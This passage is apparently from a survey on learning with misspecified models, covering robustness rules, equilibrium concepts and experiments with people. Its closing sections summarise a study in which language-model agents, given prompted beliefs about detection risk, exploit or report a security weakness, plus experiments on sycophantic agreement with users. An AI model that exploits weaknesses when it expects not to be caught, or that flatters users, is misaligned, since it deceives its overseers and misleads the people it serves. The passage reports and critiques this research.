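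To be sure of keeping its model, the agent must start out nearly certain of the hypothesis that fits. Suppose the model gives this hypothesis only 1 per cent of the weight at first, and the data can rule out the others. A rival model that gives it all the weight from the start will eventually have assigned the data about 100 times the probability, so the agent will switch. Ba proves that some rival can always displace a model that starts with too diffuse a prior. Having many rivals also makes a switch more likely, because one of them may fit well by chance. If their number is unlimited, the agent may abandon even the true model.

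Ba concludes that extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to last than extreme optimism. Pessimists stay out of the market and see nothing that contradicts them, while optimists trade and gradually learn the truth.

She also finds that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence. The overconfident worker, who blames low output on a low return to effort, shows why. If this worker can choose only an effort of 0.5 or 1, a long run at 0.5 leads them to infer a return of 0.60. That estimate predicts average output exactly and makes 0.5 the better choice, so the worker stays at 0.5, where no rival model can fit better.

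Suppose a worker whose ability is 1 believes it is 0.5 and can choose an effort of 1 or 1.6. After a long run at an effort of 1, the worker infers a return of 1.33 and prefers an effort of 1.6. After a long run at 1.6, the worker infers a return of 1.24 and prefers an effort of 1. The worker therefore keeps switching. If ability is taken to be 0.5, no single return explains the output at both efforts, so a rival model that explains both will eventually replace the worker's.

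### Errors that survive because correcting them doesn't pay

In Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), *Which misperceptions persist?*, each generation of agents learns from the data that the previous generation produced, and models become more common when they lead to actions with higher payoffs, not when they fit the data better. If everyone uses the same model, the steady states are Berk–Nash equilibria. The paper studies whether the original behaviour survives when a few agents, the mutants, adopt a larger model.

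Fudenberg and Lanzani show that every self-confirming equilibrium resists all such mutations. The old model already fits the data perfectly, so the larger one can't fit them better. If all drivers take the highway, a mutant can't learn about the back road from their trips. An error that keeps people away from the evidence against it can therefore survive both kinds of competition.

Errors about what people do see are less stable. Suppose a population of sellers faces the price-setter's problem, with one in 36 charging 10 and the rest charging 2. A few mutants allow $\alpha$, the intercept of the demand line, to be as high as 40.1 instead of 40. Their best-fit line has a slope $\beta$ of 3.37 and makes 2 look like the better price. They all charge 2 and earn 68, while the others earn 66.67 on average, so the mutants' model starts to spread. Fudenberg and Lanzani use a seller with the same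 two prices to show that even a unique equilibrium may not resist mutations.

A model that fits better can also lead to a worse action. In the earlier example, a worker thinks a progressive tax is a fixed percentage of income, and therefore works too hard. Mutants instead think it is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage. They learn the true tax rate on an extra unit of income, but only at the income everyone else earns. Income and the cost of effort are as before.

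| Tax on income $z$ | Workers | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2z^2$ | Original | 0.83 | 0.347 |
| $0.2z^2$ | Mutants | 0.67 | 0.356 |
| $0.2z^2$ | *Best choice* | *0.71* | *0.357* |
| $0.8z^2$ | Original | 0.56 | 0.154 |
| $0.8z^2$ | Mutants | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| $0.8z^2$ | *Best choice* | *0.38* | *0.192* |

With the mild tax, the mutants cut their effort slightly too far but still gain. With the steep tax, they overshoot so much that they earn less than the others and die out, even though their model fits the data better. If everyone used the mutants' model, the only equilibrium would be the best effort, 0.38, but a few mutants can't move the population to it. In other cases, mutants can overturn an error without earning more themselves, because the others learn from the data their actions produce.

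### Discounting the model's advice

An agent with no better model can keep the one it has and choose as if that model might be somewhat wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for this in 2001. If $P$ is the agent's model and $u$ the payoff from an action, the agent values the action at

$$\min_Q \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr\}.$$

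The agent looks for the distribution $Q$ under which it would do worst, with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on distributions far from its model. The lower $\lambda$ is, the more the agent allows for large errors in its model.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each probability under $P$ by $e^{-u/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

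$$\mathbb{E}_Q[u] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-u/\lambda}\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is $-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{-u/\lambda}]$.

An agent that has become certain of hypothesis A faces the earlier bet, which wins 1 on an ordinary day and loses 200 on a disastrous one.

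| $\lambda$ | Chance of disaster under $Q^*$ | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust in A) | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.74% | 0.36 |
| 50 | 5.3% | −1.66 |

The agent accepts the bet at $\lambda = 100$ and refuses it at $\lambda = 50$. It becomes cautious about disasters because $Q^*$ raises the probability of the worst outcomes, even though none of the agent's hypotheses makes disasters more common.

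The true distribution is one of the alternatives $Q$, so the true expected payoff is at least the action's value minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the model from the truth. For hypothesis A, that divergence is 0.014, so an agent that accepts only bets with a positive value can lose at most about 1.41 a day on average if $\lambda$ is 100, and 0.70 if $\lambda$ is 50. A lower $\lambda$ gives a better guarantee but makes the agent refuse more good bets. If A were true, refusing this bet would cost 0.80 a day.

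The rule offers no protection against events that the model rules out, because any $Q$ that allows them has an infinite penalty. It also ranks actions the same way as an agent that trusts $P$ fully and has the utility function $-e^{-u/\lambda}$. Choices made under a single fixed model therefore can't show whether an agent distrusts the model or dislikes risk.

### Several models, none of them trusted

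Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci extended this approach to agents with several models. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, describes their theory and builds on it. The agent has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of *structured* models, which it can defend on scientific or other grounds, but it fears that none of them is correct. In the most cautious version, it values an action at

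$$\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \min_p \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + c(p, q)\bigr\},$$

where $c$ is any suitable measure of the distance between $p$ and $q$. If $c$ is infinite whenever $p$ and $q$ differ, the agent simply takes the worst case over the set, as an infra-Bayesian agent does with a single credal set.

They derive the rule from assumptions about two rankings. The first ranks one action above another only if it is better under every structured model, allowing for error in each, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair and determines what the agent does. It must agree with the first on every pair the first ranks. A further assumption, *caution*, makes the agent choose a sure payoff unless the first ranking places the uncertain action above it. Without caution, the agent may combine the values under different models in other ways, for example by averaging them.

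With $\lambda = 100$, the disaster bet has a value of 0.36 under hypothesis A and −5.26 under hypothesis B, which has the right chance of disaster. The cautious agent refuses the bet. An agent that averages the two values accepts only if its weight on A is above 94 per cent, while an ordinary Bayesian needs only 56 per cent. But if the averaging agent also updates by Bayes' rule, its weight on A approaches 100 per cent and it eventually accepts.

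### Trust that depends on fit

These rules require someone to choose $\lambda$. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), Giacomo Lanzani makes the agent's concern depend on how badly its model has fitted the data.

In the bet on disasters, the observed frequencies will keep matching A if A is true, so $\lambda$ can rise and the agent can take a good bet. If disasters are ten times as frequent as A predicts, the poor fit lowers $\lambda$ until the agent stops betting.

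It works less well for the price-setter. The standard deviation of sales is 1, so the Hansen–Sargent value of charging a price $p$ is the expected revenue minus $p^2/(2\lambda)$. After a long run at a price of 2, the seller's line predicts revenue of 68 at that price and 100 at a price of 10. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the value is 66 at a price of 2 and 50 at a price of 10, so the seller stays at 2, which is the better price. But the line fits the sales at 2 perfectly, and the seller is no longer testing it at 10. If the good fit raises $\lambda$ above 1.5, the seller tries 10 again. Sales there are much lower than predicted, which lowers $\lambda$ and sends the seller back to 2, and the cycle can repeat.

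### Equilibrium among cautious players

Formenti asks what steady behaviour looks like when all the players in a game distrust their models. Members of large populations meet repeatedly to play the game, and afterwards each sees some feedback about what the others did. In a *self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification*, every action that a player uses must have a set of conjectures about the others' behaviour that meets two conditions:

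1. The action has the highest value for a player who holds these conjectures but fears that all of them may be wrong.
2. Each conjecture predicts exactly the distribution of feedback that the player gets after taking this action.

The set needn't include the truth. The second condition is stricter than the one in Berk–Nash equilibrium. For example, it excludes the price-setter's line, which mispredicts sales at both prices.

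Surprisingly, a Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies need not satisfy this definition, even though every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in the ordinary sense. In Formenti's example, one player chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if the other player goes left and 0 if they go right. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the other player goes left half the time, so both actions are worth 0.5 on average. A player who sees all the others' moves can hold only the correct conjecture, but still fears that it is slightly wrong. With $c$ equal to the squared difference in the probability of going left, this player values the risky action at only 0.25 and would never choose it. They would be indifferent only if the other player went left 75 per cent of the time.

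Formenti therefore defines a *robust Nash equilibrium*, in which each player has the correct conjecture but evaluates every action with this fear of error. He proves that one exists if $c$ is continuous or is a multiple of KL divergence, and that every such equilibrium satisfies the new definition. If players see everything the others do, the two concepts are equivalent.

Less informative feedback can only add equilibria, because it rules out fewer conjectures, but greater fear of misspecification can remove them. In the same game, always taking the risky action and always going left is an equilibrium with the distance above. If $c$ is less than half as large, the risky action is worth less than 0.5 to the first player, so the first player switches to the safe one. Formenti doesn't model how players would learn to reach any of these equilibria, and suggests Lanzani's work as a starting point.

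## Tests with people and with language models (2014–2026)

People often keep making the same mistake after years of experience. Some never see the evidence that would correct them, like the driver who avoids the back road. Others see it but have no hypothesis that fits it better, like the price-setter. Experiments with people suggest that still others may have the evidence and be able to understand it, but pay no attention to it.

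### Evidence that nobody recorded

In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods and tie them to lines in shallow water. They surveyed 489 farmers, who had on average 18 years' experience. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86 per cent couldn't say how large their pods were.

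Each farmer's pods varied widely in size, so every harvest offered evidence on whether size matters. Hanna and colleagues ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers to find out what the farmers could have learned from those harvests. For 65 farmers, they sorted pods cut in the usual way into small, medium and large, and compared the yields. They estimated that the typical farmer could have earned 7 per cent more by using only the best of the three sizes. For the other 52, they tried a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain was 38 per cent. They also tested two distances between pods on the second group's plots. Most farmers already used 15 centimetres, which was the better distance for 80 per cent of them.

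The farmers watched the trials and saw all the measurements, yet the size of their pods didn't change significantly. Hanna and colleagues then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot and pointed out which size had done best. Two months later, the farmers' average pod size, which was 106 grams before the trials, had risen by about 7 grams relative to a control group's. That estimate is imprecise, and in one of two statistical models it isn't significant even at the 10 per cent level. But both models show a clear difference between the effects of the trial alone and of the trial followed by the table. Some farmers may have been following advice, since they had been told which size did best, but only about 10 per cent had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the advice of a charity, the government or a friend.

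These farmers' hypotheses may have included the truth. In Hanna and colleagues' model, a farmer gives some prior weight to the possibility that pod size matters, but too little to make tracking it worthwhile. Without a record of pod sizes, he can't find out that he is wrong. He could correct his belief just by measuring pods he already has, whereas the driver would have to take the back road to correct hers.

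### Misreading a selected sample

Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, tested people on a problem like the one faced by the buyer who ignores selection. In each of 100 rounds, participants voted for either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. It was good a quarter of the time, but participants didn't know this. The safe project's payment varied between 1.25 and 4.75, and participants saw it before voting. Two computers also voted, and the majority decided. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority chose it.

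For 68 participants, the computers voted at random. For the other 66, both computers always voted for a good project, and each voted for a bad one a third of the time. A participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which in the second group happened only when the project was bad. The best policy for that group was therefore always to vote for the safe project.

A naive participant judges the risky project by how often it has turned out well when chosen. Suppose this participant votes for it whenever the safe project pays less than 3, which is half the time. Every good project is chosen, which accounts for 25 per cent of rounds. Both computers vote for a bad project one-ninth of the time. Exactly one does so four-ninths of the time, and the participant votes with it in half of those cases. A third of bad projects are therefore chosen, which accounts for another 25 per cent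 of rounds. Since half of the chosen risky projects are good, the participant values the risky project at 3 and keeps the same cut-off.

Esponda and Vespa's *Supplement to "Endogenous sample selection"* (2018) gives the average cut-offs of participants whose choices had settled. The predictions in the table are for people who don't mind risk.

| Computers | Best cut-off | Naive cut-off | Average cut-off |
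|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at random | 2 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Recognize good projects | 1 | 3 | 2.29 |

Participants' cut-off was about 0.4 higher when the computers were informative, whereas people who understood selection would have lowered it. Only a couple of participants seemed to understand the problem. Dislike of risk explains only part of the gap between 2.29 and 3. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median participant gave rounds decided by their own vote four to five times as much weight as other rounds. This helped a little, because a risky project that went through on the participant's vote was always bad.

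The results are consistent with participants assuming that the computers' votes have nothing to do with a project's quality. They did not have to assume this, because they were told that the computers might make either kind of mistake at any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, a range that included the true rates. Esponda and Vespa note that a person who assigned even a small prior probability to the votes being informative would be expected to discover eventually that they were. But the incentive to discover this was weak, because the naive cut-off earned about 94 per cent as much as the best one.

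In 2024, Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel found that giving people correct information can slow their learning if they put it into a wrong model. Participants estimated the chance that a project would succeed, given the verdict of a test. Fifteen per cent of projects succeeded, and the test was right 80 per cent of the time. After a positive verdict the chance of success is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} \approx 0.41,$$

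but many people answer 80 per cent because they ignore how rare success is. One group knew the two figures and the other didn't. After 200 rounds of feedback, the group without the figures was closer to the right answer.

Over 200 rounds, a participant saw about 58 positive verdicts, of which about 24 were followed by success. Someone who believed the success rate after a positive verdict was 80 per cent should have expected about 46. This was strong evidence against that belief, and the other group showed that people could learn from it. The three economists conclude that a wrong model makes people confident in their first answers, so they pay less attention to feedback. Berk–Nash equilibrium doesn't capture this, because its agents use all their data however wrong their models are.

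### Overconfident learners

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, predicted that overconfident people make worse decisions as they learn, like the worker who blames low output on a low return to effort. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants had to learn an unknown state from output that also depended on their own relative performance. In an example from the paper, an overconfident person's performance is 47.5 per cent, but he believes it is between 55 and 60.

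Overconfident participants repeatedly chose suboptimal actions, misinterpreted the output and became increasingly wrong about the state, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, which supports the theory only in part, participants took incorrectly marked tests and tried to learn how accurate the marker was. Overconfident participants had a lower opinion of the marker, but there was no evidence that this was because of how they learned. They may have distrusted the marker from the start.

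### A model of deception

*Epistemic Traps* proposes that some failures of language models are rational responses to a wrong model of the world. In its account of deception, an agent can either exploit a security weakness or report it. Reporting always pays 10. Exploiting pays 100 if the agent gets away with it and −100 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is $p$, the two choices are equally good when

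$$100(1-p) - 100p = 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.45.$$

The agent's hypothesis class is a range of values for $p$. Suppose the true risk is 60 per cent, so exploiting loses 20 on average.

| Risks the agent considers possible | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | Always exploits |
| 10 to 60% | Reporting is an equilibrium and exploiting isn't, but both are rationalizable |
| 90 to 100% | Always reports |

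No matter how often the overconfident agent is caught, its best-fit hypothesis is still a 10 per cent risk, so exploiting seems to be worth 80. The pessimistic agent always reports, whatever the true risk, and would forgo 90 each time if the risk were zero.

The agent in the middle row has the truth among its hypotheses. If it always reports, it gets no evidence about the risk, so its problem is missing data, not misspecification. *Epistemic Traps* makes the same distinction and calls the problem "identification failure". But its analysis overstates how long the danger lasts for a Bayesian with a full memory. Such an agent would learn the true risk if it kept exploiting, and later reports wouldn't erase what it had learned. Exploiting remains rationalizable only because the definition allows any belief that fits a record containing only reports.

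### Instructions in place of beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* tested this theory on six language models from four developers, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 nano. Each run had 50 steps, and at each step the prompt listed the last 10 actions and their results. The true risk varied from 0 to 100 per cent in 10-point increments, and each combination of model, risk and type of agent had 10 runs.

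Each agent's system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, set its beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10 per cent and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90 per cent. The third agent had to use the observed frequency of detection as its estimate, but keep that estimate between 10 and 60 per cent.

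In the last 40 per cent of each run, the overconfident agents exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. The pessimistic agents almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The third type exploited less as the risk rose, but often kept exploiting to some extent when the risk was above 45 per cent.

*Epistemic Traps* concludes that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe. But a model told to ignore its failures may simply be following the instruction. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the agent's highest priority, so it changed the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. The third agent's short memory may explain its behaviour, because after ten reports in a row the prompt no longer contains any evidence of past detections.

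### Agreeing with users

The other experiment in *Epistemic Traps* doesn't dictate beliefs. It concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In the theory, the agent either agrees with a false claim or corrects it, and then the user approves or doesn't. The agent assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$, correcting wins it with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a user who likes both responses or neither. Let $\pi$ be the share of rounds in which it agrees, and $p_S$ and $p_H$ the true approval rates for agreeing and correcting. The best-fit hypothesis is

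$$\theta = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and the agent agrees whenever this is above one half. Correcting is the better choice in all three rows below.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | θ after always agreeing | θ after always correcting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | Can settle on either |
| 20% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keeps switching |

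The experiment used the same six models and 100 combinations of approval rates, again with 50 steps and 10 runs for each. The prompt contained instructions to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the record of past scores. The models nearly always corrected the user when correction alone had a high approval rate, and nearly always agreed when agreement alone did. When both rates were high, the results varied widely between runs. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both rates were low.

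This matches the theory, but it also matches the much simpler rule of repeating whatever just won approval and otherwise switching. That rule switches in 20 per cent of rounds when both responses have 80 per cent approval, and in 80 per cent of rounds when both have 20 per cent. A model can also keep agreeing because it has never tried correcting the user, even if its hypotheses include the truth. A sharper test would show the model a record with nine agreements for every correction, and approval rates of 60 per cent for agreeing and 80 per cent for correcting. The best-fit $\theta$ for this record is 0.56, so the theory predicts that the model will agree, while a learner that compared the two rates would correct the user.

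*Epistemic Traps* treats adding results to the prompt as a form of Bayesian updating, which is only roughly true. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether the forecasts of several language models form a martingale, as a Bayesian's must when the order of the data doesn't matter, and found violations.

### Learning outside the training tasks

Departing from Bayesian behaviour can help a neural network with problems outside its training. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues showed this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each network on a fixed collection of regression tasks, each with its own eight weights. The network had to predict outputs from up to 16 noisy examples in its prompt.

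The best predictor for the training tasks is a Bayesian whose hypotheses are exactly those tasks. On a new task, this Bayesian moves towards the training task that fits best, and predicts badly. Networks trained on few tasks behaved the same way. But above a threshold between 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that allows any list of weights. They then did well on new tasks but lost some accuracy on the training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian in this setting, with a bell-shaped prior over all possible weights. The networks therefore acted as if their hypothesis class were much larger than the set of tasks they had trained on.

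This ability can disappear with further training. Liam Carroll and colleagues found in 2025 that a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks may at first behave like ridge regression and later specialize in those tasks. That year, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explained such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing the tasks gives better predictions on the training data but requires a more complex solution, so a network tends to find the simpler general method first and memorizes only if the gain in accuracy is large enough.
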